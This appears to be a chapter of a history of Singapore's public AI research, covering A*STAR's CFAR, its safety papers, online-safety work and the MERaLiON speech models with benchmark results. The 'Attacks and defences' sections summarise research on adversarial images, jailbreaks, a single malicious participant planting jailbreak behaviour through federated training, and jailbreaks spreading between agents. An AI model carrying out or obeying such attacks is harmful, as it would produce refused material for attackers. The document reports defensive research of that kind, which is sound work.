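A*STAR set up the Centre for Frontier AI Research (CFAR, pronounced "see-far") for basic AI research in 2022, during this plan. By that summer it was offering research funds, with Ivor Tsang as director and Ong Yew Soon, A*STAR's chief AI scientist, as adviser (A*STAR, 2022). It officially opened on 7 December. A*STAR advertised CFAR posts under its Institute of High Performance Computing (IHPC), which merged with I²R in July 2026. CFAR was still announcing work under its own name in November 2026.

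It started with three themes, which A*STAR (2022) set out at the opening. One was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that reasons more like people do and copes with unexpected situations. Another was sustainable AI, which uses less data and energy. The third was resilient and safe AI, meaning models that can recover when new data differ from their training data. This problem can arise when a chest X-ray program is used at a new hospital with different scanners.

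Ong also helped to set the national agenda. From August 2021 to January 2023 he led a study for the National Research Foundation (NRF) on where Singapore should invest in AI research. His team, which included the CFAR scientist Cheston Tan, proposed four foundations in the NRF's *A Foundational Research Capabilities Report on New Foundations of AI* (2023): responsible AI; sustainable AI; "rationalizable" AI, whose behaviour people can explain; and "synergistic" AI, in which people and machines complement one another. Khoo and Lee describe the study as a key reference for the country's priorities. A*STAR's researchers thus helped to write the priorities under which they worked, which helps explain why CFAR's themes fit them well.

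The team also recommended judging AI research by its effect on the world as well as by publications. Publications are much easier to count. The announcements for 2026 on CFAR's news page add up to at least 101 papers accepted at ten conferences (A*STAR). Acceptance means that outside reviewers thought a paper was sound and new, but it is weak evidence that anyone uses the result.

### Attacks and defences

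Much of CFAR's work on trust concerns adversarial attacks, in which someone changes an input slightly to make a model go wrong. Take a picture *x* whose correct label is *y*. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with no pixel changed by more than ε

Here *f* is the model and L measures how wrong its answer is. If ε is small enough, a person sees no difference between the two pictures, but the model may classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

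*Defending LVLMs Against Vision Attacks through Partial-Perception Supervision*, by Zhou, Li and colleagues, describes a CFAR defence against altered images. A*STAR lists the paper in *16 Papers Accepted at ICML 2025* (2025). The attacker's alteration, δ, usually has to fit the whole image, so cropping the image tends to spoil the attack. The defence therefore has a model interpret part of the image as well as the whole, and the partial view can prompt the model to correct its answer. If the image is clean, the model keeps its original answer. The method needs no retraining and no access to the model's inner workings, so a company could add it to a model it had bought.

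Liu, Du and colleagues use a related idea in *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models*. Their method works on models such as CLIP, which match pictures with descriptions. While the model is in use, the method makes its interpretation of an image consistent in meaning and across different views. According to A*STAR's *28 Papers Accepted at ICML 2026* (2026), the method significantly improves robustness on 22 benchmarks without reducing ordinary accuracy, and also works on a medical version of CLIP. Testing on 22 benchmarks is broad, but the strength of the attacks matters more, because an attacker who knows about a consistency check can search for a δ that passes it.

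A successful attack is easier to establish than a successful defence, because one working example proves that a weakness exists, whereas a defence has to hold against attacks that nobody has tried yet. In *DepthVanish*, one of the papers in A*STAR's *14 Papers Accepted at NeurIPS 2025*, Xing, Cao and colleagues attacked systems that judge distance by comparing the views from two cameras. Patches with simple repeated patterns failed in the physical world, but they fooled leading systems when the researchers added striped gaps and adjusted the gaps and the pattern together. Developers of robots that steer by such cameras can now test for this weakness.

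### Language models that forget their manners

Language models have their own version of the problem, called jailbreaking, in which someone gets a model to produce material that its developer trained it to refuse. Refusals can also weaken without an attacker when a company trains a bought model further on its own documents, sometimes even if the documents are harmless. *Safe Delta*, by Lu, Liu and colleagues, describes a method for preserving a model's safety through further training on many kinds of data.

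Collaborative training carries a different risk. Hospitals that cannot share patient records can each train a copy of a model and send back only the changes, Δ. In the simplest version, a central computer averages them:

new model = old model + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

Tang, Tang and colleagues showed in *Ghost in the Cloud*, listed in A*STAR's *17 Papers Accepted at ICLR 2026*, that a single malicious participant can plant jailbreak knowledge in a shared model. In a group of ten hospitals, each has only a tenth of the influence, but one could still do this. Keeping the data hidden protects privacy but also stops the organiser from checking what each participant taught the model. A government that asks for both privacy and safety may have to accept less of one.

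Wu, Zhang and colleagues studied groups of AI agents that exchange messages and images, where a jailbreak can spread from one agent to another. Their defence, *Cowpox*, gives a few agents a "cure" that spreads through the same exchanges and lets the system repair itself. This presumably requires some agents that the attack has not reached or cannot corrupt.

A model that refuses a dangerous request in the first message may agree to it after a long conversation, so testing it only with single questions can overstate its safety. Li, Zhang and colleagues built STAR, a tool that treats the conversation so far as changing the model's state and tracks how its safety shifts from turn to turn. In *When Search Goes Wrong*, Ou, Chen and colleagues looked for failures that arise when a model searches the web, which tests of the model alone would miss.

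### Knowing when a model might be wrong

For a screening program like SELENA+, deliberate attacks are probably a smaller worry than ordinary mistakes. The program can pass difficult cases to a person only if it can identify them. Researchers call a model calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it gets about 90% of cases right when it rates them 90% certain.

A model can look calibrated on its training data and still be overconfident about new patients. Futami and the CFAR scientist Atsushi Nitanda studied this in *Smooth Calibration Error*. They proved a bound of the form

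calibration error on new cases ≤ calibration error on training cases + generalisation gap

A developer can measure the first term on the right, so the remaining task is to show that the gap is small. Bounds of this kind normally assume that the new cases come from the same source as the old ones, so they no longer apply if the clinic buys a different camera. CFAR's original safety theme was about this sort of change.

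*BARREL*, by Yang, Tu and colleagues, presents a practical method for training language models that reason at length before answering. The models learn to reason more concisely and to reply "I don't know" when they are uncertain. A useful test has to count both the wrong answers that the model avoids and the right answers that it now withholds. These measures are closely related to the false alarms and misses in I²R's speech evaluations.

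### Online safety

A*STAR also hosts the Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety (CATOS), which opened on 15 May 2024. iTnews Asia put the planned investment at US$37 million, or about S$50 million at the time. According to GovInsider, the communications ministry and the National Research Foundation support the centre. Its director, Yinping Yang, said its work has three parts: the underlying technology, the engineering that turns it into systems, and easy-to-use applications. Josephine Teo, the minister at the launch, presented the centre as an addition to existing laws and public education.

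The two main technical ways to deal with manipulated pictures and video are detectors and watermarks. A detector looks for traces left by editing or generation. A watermark is a signal that an image's maker hides in the image so that software can check for it later. CFAR has worked on both. It took on an AI Singapore project called "Sequential Deepfake Attribution", and its scientist Zhang Jie co-wrote *Mask Image Watermarking*, which presents a method for marking images. Detectors have to keep up with each new way of making fakes, while watermarks help only if the image's maker cooperated, so they do little against someone who sets out to deceive.

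A high accuracy figure for a fake-image detector can mislead when most images are genuine. Suppose a detector is right 99% of the time for both genuine and fake images, and 1,000 images in a million are fake. It would catch 990 fakes but also flag 9,990 genuine images, so only about 9% of its warnings would be correct. A platform that deleted every flagged image would mostly be deleting genuine ones.

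### Who does the testing

The government's best-known AI testing tool, AI Verify, comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the sector, rather than from A*STAR. IMDA developed it so that organisations could check their systems against governance principles, as Forbes and colleagues describe. In June 2022, at a conference where IMDA was promoting AI Verify, Teo announced a separate Digital Trust Centre to lead research on trust technologies, including ways to analyse data while keeping it private (CybersecAsia, 2022). Nanyang Technological University hosts that centre and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

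A*STAR's documented connection to this group is through research. The CFAR scientist Joey Zhou led a Digital Trust Centre project on sharing data privately through cloud services. A*STAR also has a small part in setting rules. It introduced guidelines with the National Research Foundation for the responsible use of AI in research funding, which stress openness, data sharing and reproducible results.

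### Reliability and alignment

CFAR had 75 papers in the four conference lists from 2025 and 2026. By A*STAR's titles and short summaries, 22 of them, or 29%, are mainly about trust:

| Subject | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks, and tests that look for failures | 8 | *DepthVanish* |
| Defences | 6 | *Cowpox* |
| Removing or marking content | 4 | *Mask Image Watermarking* |
| Predicting errors and expressing uncertainty | 4 | *BARREL* |

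None of the 22 papers is chiefly about explaining a model's individual decisions, although officials had cited black-box models as one of their main reasons for funding the field. The lists leave out papers from the rest of A*STAR, so they understate the agency's total output. They can also make its contribution to a paper look larger than it was. A*STAR congratulated only one of *Safe Delta*'s eight authors, Ong, as its own, and he is also a professor at Nanyang Technological University.

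Nearly all of this is research on reliability: whether today's systems work properly under attack, in new conditions or in the hands of someone careless. Alignment research asks whether a system pursues what people want, and it becomes harder as systems grow more capable than the people checking them. CFAR has published a little on the methods that developers use to align current models. One of these, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. Write *m* for how strongly the model favours the better answer (the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities) and *r* for the same quantity in a frozen reference copy. Training reduces

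−log σ(β(m − r))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant. Suppose the reference favours the worse answer, with *r* = −2, and training has brought the model to *m* = −1. The model still favours the worse answer. But *m* − *r* is now 1, so training treats the pair as mostly learned and eases off. With β = 1, the push towards the better answer has fallen to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. It would be 0.73 without the reference. Yuan, Yu and colleagues identified this fault and proposed HyPO, a one-line change that ignores the reference when it is pessimistic in this way.

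HyPO still depends on people being able to tell which answer is better. Alignment researchers worry about what happens when people can't, and one way to study this is to have a weak model supervise a stronger one. Dong, Zhang and colleagues used this set-up in *Robust SuperAlignment*, but their aim was to make image-and-text models more robust. None of the 75 summaries describes research on whether a highly capable system would deceive its overseers or resist correction. CFAR's present research pillars include "Ethical and Trustworthy AI" and "Agentic Super Intelligence", the second of which A*STAR describes as autonomous agents that "learn, reason, collaborate, and continually improve".

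## Foundation models and the merger of the institutes, 2023 to 2026

On 4 December 2023 Singapore announced the National Multimodal Large Language Model Programme, a two-year, S$70 million effort to build large language models for Southeast Asia that handle speech as well as text. The National Research Foundation funded it under the RIE2025 plan. IMDA, the regulator behind AI Verify, launched it with AI Singapore and A*STAR, and the National Supercomputing Centre supplied the computing power.

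AI Singapore took charge of text and planned to enlarge its existing open model, SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network), to between 30 and 50 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. I²R took charge of speech, with a model meant to detect non-verbal cues as well as words so that SEA-LION could better interpret what a user wanted.

The partners gave a cultural reason and a technical one for building regional models. In A*STAR's *Singapore pioneers S$70m flagship AI initiative* (2023), they argued that most large language models came from Western countries with different values and norms, and that there was a "strategic need to develop sovereign capabilities". The technical reason, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to channel US$52 million into building capacities*, was that Southeast Asian languages are scarce online, so global models may not have enough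 text to learn them from. Local accents and code-switching make speech even harder to learn. Nearly all the published evidence comes from counting models' mistakes, which can test the technical argument but shows little about values.

### How MERaLiON works

I²R released its speech model, MERaLiON (Multimodal Empathetic Reasoning and Learning in One Network), in December 2024. One of the senior researchers was Aw Ai Ti, who had shared the 2013 President's Technology Award for the Abacus engine. *MERaLiON-AudioLLM* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with three parts.

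The first part is an encoder, which turns sound into vectors (lists of numbers). I²R started with the encoder from Whisper-large-v2, a speech recogniser from the American company OpenAI. The encoder converts the 480,000 measurements of the sound wave in a 30-second clip into 1,500 vectors of 1,280 numbers each, one for each fiftieth of a second.

A language model also works with vectors, usually one for each word or piece of a word, but their length differs from that of the sound vectors. An adapter therefore converts the sound vectors. It joins every 15 neighbouring vectors end to end, which leaves 100 vectors of 19,200 numbers. A small network then shrinks each of these to the length the language model uses. Each resulting vector covers 0.3 seconds of sound, roughly a syllable or a short word.

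The language model receives these 100 vectors along with a written instruction, such as "Please transcribe this speech", and writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. I²R used SEA-LION v3 as the language model, which AI Singapore had made by training Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on another 200 billion tokens. MERaLiON therefore combines an OpenAI model and a Google model, both adapted in Singapore.

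Training adjusts the system to reduce

L = −Σ log P(yₗ | earlier tokens, audio, instruction)

where yₗ is the correct token at position *l*. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, that token adds 0.11 to the total. At a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.30, so the model pays heavily for being confident and wrong.

I²R trained MERaLiON in two stages. It began by training Whisper further on transcribed local speech. Then it trained all three parts together on tasks such as transcription, translation, summaries and questions about a recording. In this second stage the researchers changed the encoder and adapter freely but protected most of the language model with a method called LoRA, which leaves a large table of weights W as it is and adds the product of two thin tables:

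new W = W + BA

If the matrix W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. At the rank I²R chose, B and A would together hold 64,000. The final training run took two days on 128 Nvidia H100 processors.

He and colleagues put the training data at 260,000 hours. A large share came from IMDA's National Speech Corpus, which has about 10,600 hours of Singaporeans speaking English. The 260,000 hours presumably count many recordings several times, because one conversation can be used for a transcript, a summary and a set of questions. The corpus includes 6,000 hours of people reading from scripts, 1,300 hours of simulated phone calls to banks, ministries and the like, and 900 hours of conversations that switch between Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English) and Chinese, Malay or Tamil. The team had to filter out many wrong labels, but it kept exclamations such as "walao".

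I²R trained one large speech model from scratch, described in *MERaLiON-SpeechEncoder* (Huzaifah, Lin and colleagues, 2024). The network learned from 200,000 hours of untranscribed speech by predicting parts of the recordings that had been hidden. It supported mainly English. The first MERaLiON-AudioLLM used Whisper instead, and He and colleagues left using I²R's own encoder for future work.

### Results on AudioBench

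I²R tested MERaLiON on *AudioBench*, a benchmark from the same laboratory that combines 26 datasets, seven of them new, covering eight tasks. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2024) argued that there was no comprehensive test of whether audio models could follow instructions about what was in a recording. They released the data and scoring tools so that others could repeat the tests. But seven of the eight people who wrote the MERaLiON report had also built AudioBench, so, unlike the NIST speech evaluations, it was not an outside test.

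For transcription, the benchmark uses the word error rate:

(words replaced + words left out + words added) / words actually spoken

The word error rate can go above 100% if a program adds enough words. For the other tasks in the table below, a language model grades the answers, and higher scores are better. He and colleagues compared MERaLiON with three other audio models and with a cascade, in which plain Whisper transcribes the recording and SEA-LION v3 answers from the transcript.

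| Test | MERaLiON | Qwen2-Audio | WavLLM | SALMONN | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Word error rate (lower is better)** | | | | | |
| Audiobooks, clear recordings | 3% | 3% | 2% | 10% | 3% |
| Company earnings calls, 2021 set | 17% | 19% | 65% | 26% | 11% |
| Singaporean names, food and brands | 5% | 19% | 45% | 42% | 33% |
| Singaporean code-switching | 40% | 56% | 114% | 76% | 48% |
| **Score (higher is better)** | | | | | |
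| Questions on Singaporean public speeches | 60.3 | 58.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 73.1 |
| Questions on code-switched conversations | 49.0 | 39.6 | 46.6 | 36.6 | 60.2 |
| Recognising emotion | 30.2 | 40.5 | 41.1 | 30.7 | 47.4 |

On names and brands, Whisper got a third of the words wrong and MERaLiON one in twenty, which supports the case for local training. MERaLiON had the advantage of training on other recordings from the same corpus, but local corpora are collected to provide that advantage. On code-switching, which was one of the programme's main justifications, MERaLiON beat every rival but still got 40% of the words wrong.

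The cascade's results are more awkward for I²R. It scored higher on all eight question-answering tests, by between 1.8 and 18.3 points, although it used the same language model and usually had a worse transcript of Singaporean speech. Joining the parts together seems to have done some damage, and He and colleagues reported that training had caused the model to lose some of its ability to follow written instructions.

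A single model should at least be better at picking up tone of voice, which a transcript leaves out. MERaLiON identified a speaker's gender 99.5% of the time, compared with 35.3% for the cascade. But although MERaLiON has "Empathetic" in its name, the cascade was much better at recognising emotion, presumably because the words in those clips gave the emotion away.

### Later versions and other tests

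I²R offered the second generation, MERaLiON-2, in three versions: a general model and a transcription model with 10 billion parameters each, and a smaller model with 3 billion. *MLX Port for Apple Silicon* is a conversion of the 3-billion-parameter model for Apple computers.

MERaLiON-3-10B followed. It accepts up to five minutes of audio, where the 2024 model accepted 30 seconds, and still builds on Gemma 2. These are the average scores that the MERaLiON team published:

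| Task | MERaLiON-3 | MERaLiON-2 | Qwen3 Omni | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's age group | 76.8 | 61.8 | 70.4 | 77.0 | 68.9 |
| Speaker's gender | 92.7 | 54.2 | 95.3 | 81.7 | 40.3 |
| Questions about what people said | 59.6 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 57.5 |
| Questions that also involve tone and other sounds | 57.0 | 48.3 | 54.2 | 54.1 | 54.5 |

The model improved most on non-verbal cues, which were I²R's original assignment. On questions about the words alone, the best three models score about the same. By the team's count, the model ranked first in 31 of 59 tests, again on the team's own benchmark. Its average transcription error rate on AudioBench was 13.3%, down from 14.9% for the general MERaLiON-2 model.

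Both the 2024 model and MERaLiON-3 come with a warning that I²R has not specifically trained them for safety and that they may produce harmful material. Users have to do the safety work themselves, even though other A*STAR researchers study this problem.

In August 2026, *MERaLiON-GR* (2026) presented a separate model just for recognising a speaker's gender, with the general MERaLiON-2 as one of the baselines.

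Comparisons across more languages show where MERaLiON is strong. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-SpeechBench*, tested 15 models in 11 languages. Most of the team worked at I²R's successor institute, so this is another in-house benchmark, though one on which the house model did not win overall. The table gives transcription error rates, with an average for Singapore's four official languages calculated from the first four columns. (For languages written without spaces, the researchers counted characters instead of words.)

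| Model | English | Mandarin | Malay | Tamil | Average of these four | All 11 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERaLiON-2-10B | 7% | 9% | 13% | 38% | 17% | 30% |
| Qwen3 Omni | 9% | 6% | 29% | 44% | 22% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11% | 18% | 11% | 27% | 17% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 9% | 17% | 41% | 20% | 24% |

MERaLiON-2 was the best open model over all 11 languages and matched Google's commercial model on Singapore's four official languages, but it fell far behind in Burmese, Khmer and Lao. No model in the table came close to producing a usable transcript of Tamil, one of the four official languages. The test did not include MERaLiON-3 or a newer Gemini that Google had released by then, so its results are out of date for both model families.

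The closest thing to an outside test of MERaLiON-2 comes from a competitor, the Singapore company Knovel Engineering. In *Polyglot-Lion*, Knovel's Dang and Ngo (2026) took a small, 1.7-billion-parameter speech recogniser from Alibaba's Qwen family and trained it further on 783 hours of public recordings. They repeated the scarcer recordings so that English, Mandarin, Tamil and Malay each made up a quarter of the total. Over 12 datasets, their model had an average error rate of 14.85%, compared with 14.32% for the transcription version of MERaLiON-2, and was about 20 times faster.

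Dang and Ngo, a two-person team, nearly matched the national model, MERaLiON, at transcription. They spent US$81 on training and estimated MERaLiON's cost at US$18,862. That estimate works out at about US$3 an hour for each of 128 processors over two days, so it seems to cover a single training run, but not salaries, data or failed experiments. Their model also had an advantage in the comparison because it had trained on other recordings from the same 12 datasets. None of those datasets was specifically about code-switching. Their model only transcribes, while MERaLiON also summarises and answers questions.

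That doesn't settle whether attaching a good speech recogniser to a language model is enough. *SEA-HELM Audio* (Adila, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested such cascades on the same questions as text and as synthetic speech. With speech, accuracy dropped by 9 to 18.5 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and by 20 to 43 on tasks that required following instructions. The drop was largest for Tamil. Transcription errors evidently do a lot of harm to the language model's answers, a problem I²R hoped to avoid by building a single model.

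### Train or adapt?

A small country that wants its own language model can train one from scratch or adapt one that a foreign company has released. Training from scratch gives the country control over what the model learns and protects it if foreign companies stop sharing their models. It also gives local engineers practice, and developing talent was the programme's first listed aim. The main argument for adapting is that it costs less.

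In practice Singapore has chosen to adapt. The 2023 announcement described SEA-LION as "specifically pre-trained" for the region, but later versions have all started from someone else's work:

| SEA-LION version | Foreign models it builds on |
|---|---|
| v3 | Google's Gemma 2 |
| v4 | Google's Gemma 3; Alibaba's Qwen3-32B |
| v4.5 | Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B |
| v4.8 | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 |

Other developers do the same. *OpenSeal* (2026) notes that two other regional families, Sailor and SeaLLM, also start from existing open models.

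The Alibaba version attracted attention because it replaced an American supplier with a Chinese one. According to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), Alibaba had trained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens, and the partners added 100 billion from Southeast Asia, or about 0.3% as much. To train the model from scratch, Singapore would have had to pay for the first 36 trillion as well.

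A small amount of additional training can still improve a model substantially. In *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), AI Singapore reported that adaptation raised the larger Nemotron model's score on SEA-HELM, its own test of regional languages, from 49.3 to 63.4, and the smaller model's from 46.1 to 51.6. The main training runs for the two models took about 9,600 processor-hours, which would cost roughly US$30,000 at Dang and Ngo's rate of US$3 per hour. These figures exclude the later training in following instructions, which contributed to both scores.

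But AI Singapore also inherited the original models' weaknesses. It kept Nemotron's tokenizer, which splits text into the small units, called tokens, that a model processes. For the smaller model, this tokenizer produced about five times as many tokens in Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer. A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so a Tamil user can give it about a fifth as much text. More Tamil training data cannot fully make up for this. Replacing the tokenizer would have meant changing parts of the model that Nvidia had already trained, so the team postponed it.

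The evidence on cost and performance clearly favours adapting existing models. Sovereignty is a stronger argument for training from scratch, because Google, Alibaba and Nvidia could all stop releasing models. Singapore would keep the copies it had but would miss the next generation. AI Singapore has moved between suppliers easily so far, which suggests that it depends on open models in general more than on any one company. This is a better reason to keep people who know how to train a model than to train every model from scratch. The government is also adding computing capacity, and launched a new supercomputer, Aspire 2B, in June 2026. At the launch, the minister Josephine Teo said researchers could now train models in Singapore that had previously been too large (Abu Hassan, 2026, *Singapore Launches Aspire 2B Supercomputer To Advance AI, Climate Research*).

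Public data may turn out to matter more than any of the models, because a model goes out of date within a year or two and anyone can use recordings of how Singaporeans talk to adapt the next one. Dang and Ngo, for example, used 148 hours of the National Speech Corpus for their US$81 system.

There is less evidence of use. MERaLiON-3's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, showed 526 downloads in a month. That is low for a national flagship, although a single download can serve a large organisation. On 18 November 2026 the Singapore bank UOB announced that it was deploying a tool based on MERaLiON for staff who advise customers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam. Cher (2026) reports in *UOB to deploy A\*Star AI model Meralion for customer interactions* that the tool interprets customers' questions across languages and accents and shows the adviser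 product details and risk disclosures.

UOB is the kind of user the programme wanted, but a demanding one. In Liao and colleagues' test, MERaLiON-2 had an error rate of 10% in Thai and 23% in Vietnamese. A newer version may do better, and UOB keeps a person in the conversation who can ask customers to repeat themselves.

### RIE2030 and the merger

The S$37 billion RIE2030 plan came out in December 2025, and A*STAR's chairman, Tan Chorh Chuan, described it at a conference four days later. In *Strengthening Singapore's Scientific Foundations for the Next Decade*, Tan (2025) called the budget a 32% increase, which is correct relative to the S$28 billion that RIE2025 eventually reached. The increase is 48% relative to RIE2025's original budget of S$25 billion.

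AI, data and computing is one of the plan's three focus areas. Within it, a national AI research plan will set up three centres for basic AI research and push scientists in other fields to use AI. Tan said its most important goal was to attract and develop talent.

In the same speech Tan announced that A*STAR would merge I²R with IHPC, its institute for simulation and computing, mainly to put data, AI and computing "under one roof". A*STAR already hosted the national supercomputing centre and the national quantum office, but Tan thought it could do more for the country's plans in these fields. The new institute would take on larger problems and support AI work in other sciences and industries. It would also train "bilingual researchers", who understand both AI and a field such as materials or manufacturing.

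The technical case is easiest to see in what Tan called physics-informed AI. An engineer who wants to know how air flows round a part can run a simulation, which may take days. A neural network trained on past simulations can answer much faster, but it may give answers that break the laws of physics. One common remedy is to train it to reduce

error on known cases + λ × violation of the physical equations

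where λ sets how much the equations count. This takes people who understand simulation, IHPC's speciality, and people who train networks, which both institutes had. Tan hoped that such methods would let researchers get results within a day and check designs earlier.

These are reasons for the two groups to work together, but they don't explain why that required a merger. In 2002, when A*STAR created I²R, Hang Chang Chieh had complained about duplicated work and territorial researchers. Tan mentioned neither problem and praised both institutes as they were.

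The Institute of Advanced Intelligence and Computing (IAIC) began work on 1 July 2026. A*STAR (2026) announced that all earlier projects would continue under the new name, so MERaLiON now belongs to IAIC. Su Yi is its executive director. A*STAR says the institute's mission is to deliver "end-to-end mission outcomes for Singapore at speed and scale".

The first new project IAIC has publicised is HELIX, a laboratory automation project that A*STAR introduced on 11 September under the headline "From AI Assistance to Autonomous Experimentation". IAIC had been hiring for similar work since July. A*STAR's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Advanced Manufacturing, IAIC* (2026) was for an engineer to connect AI agents with robots and scientific instruments so that they could run experiments by themselves.
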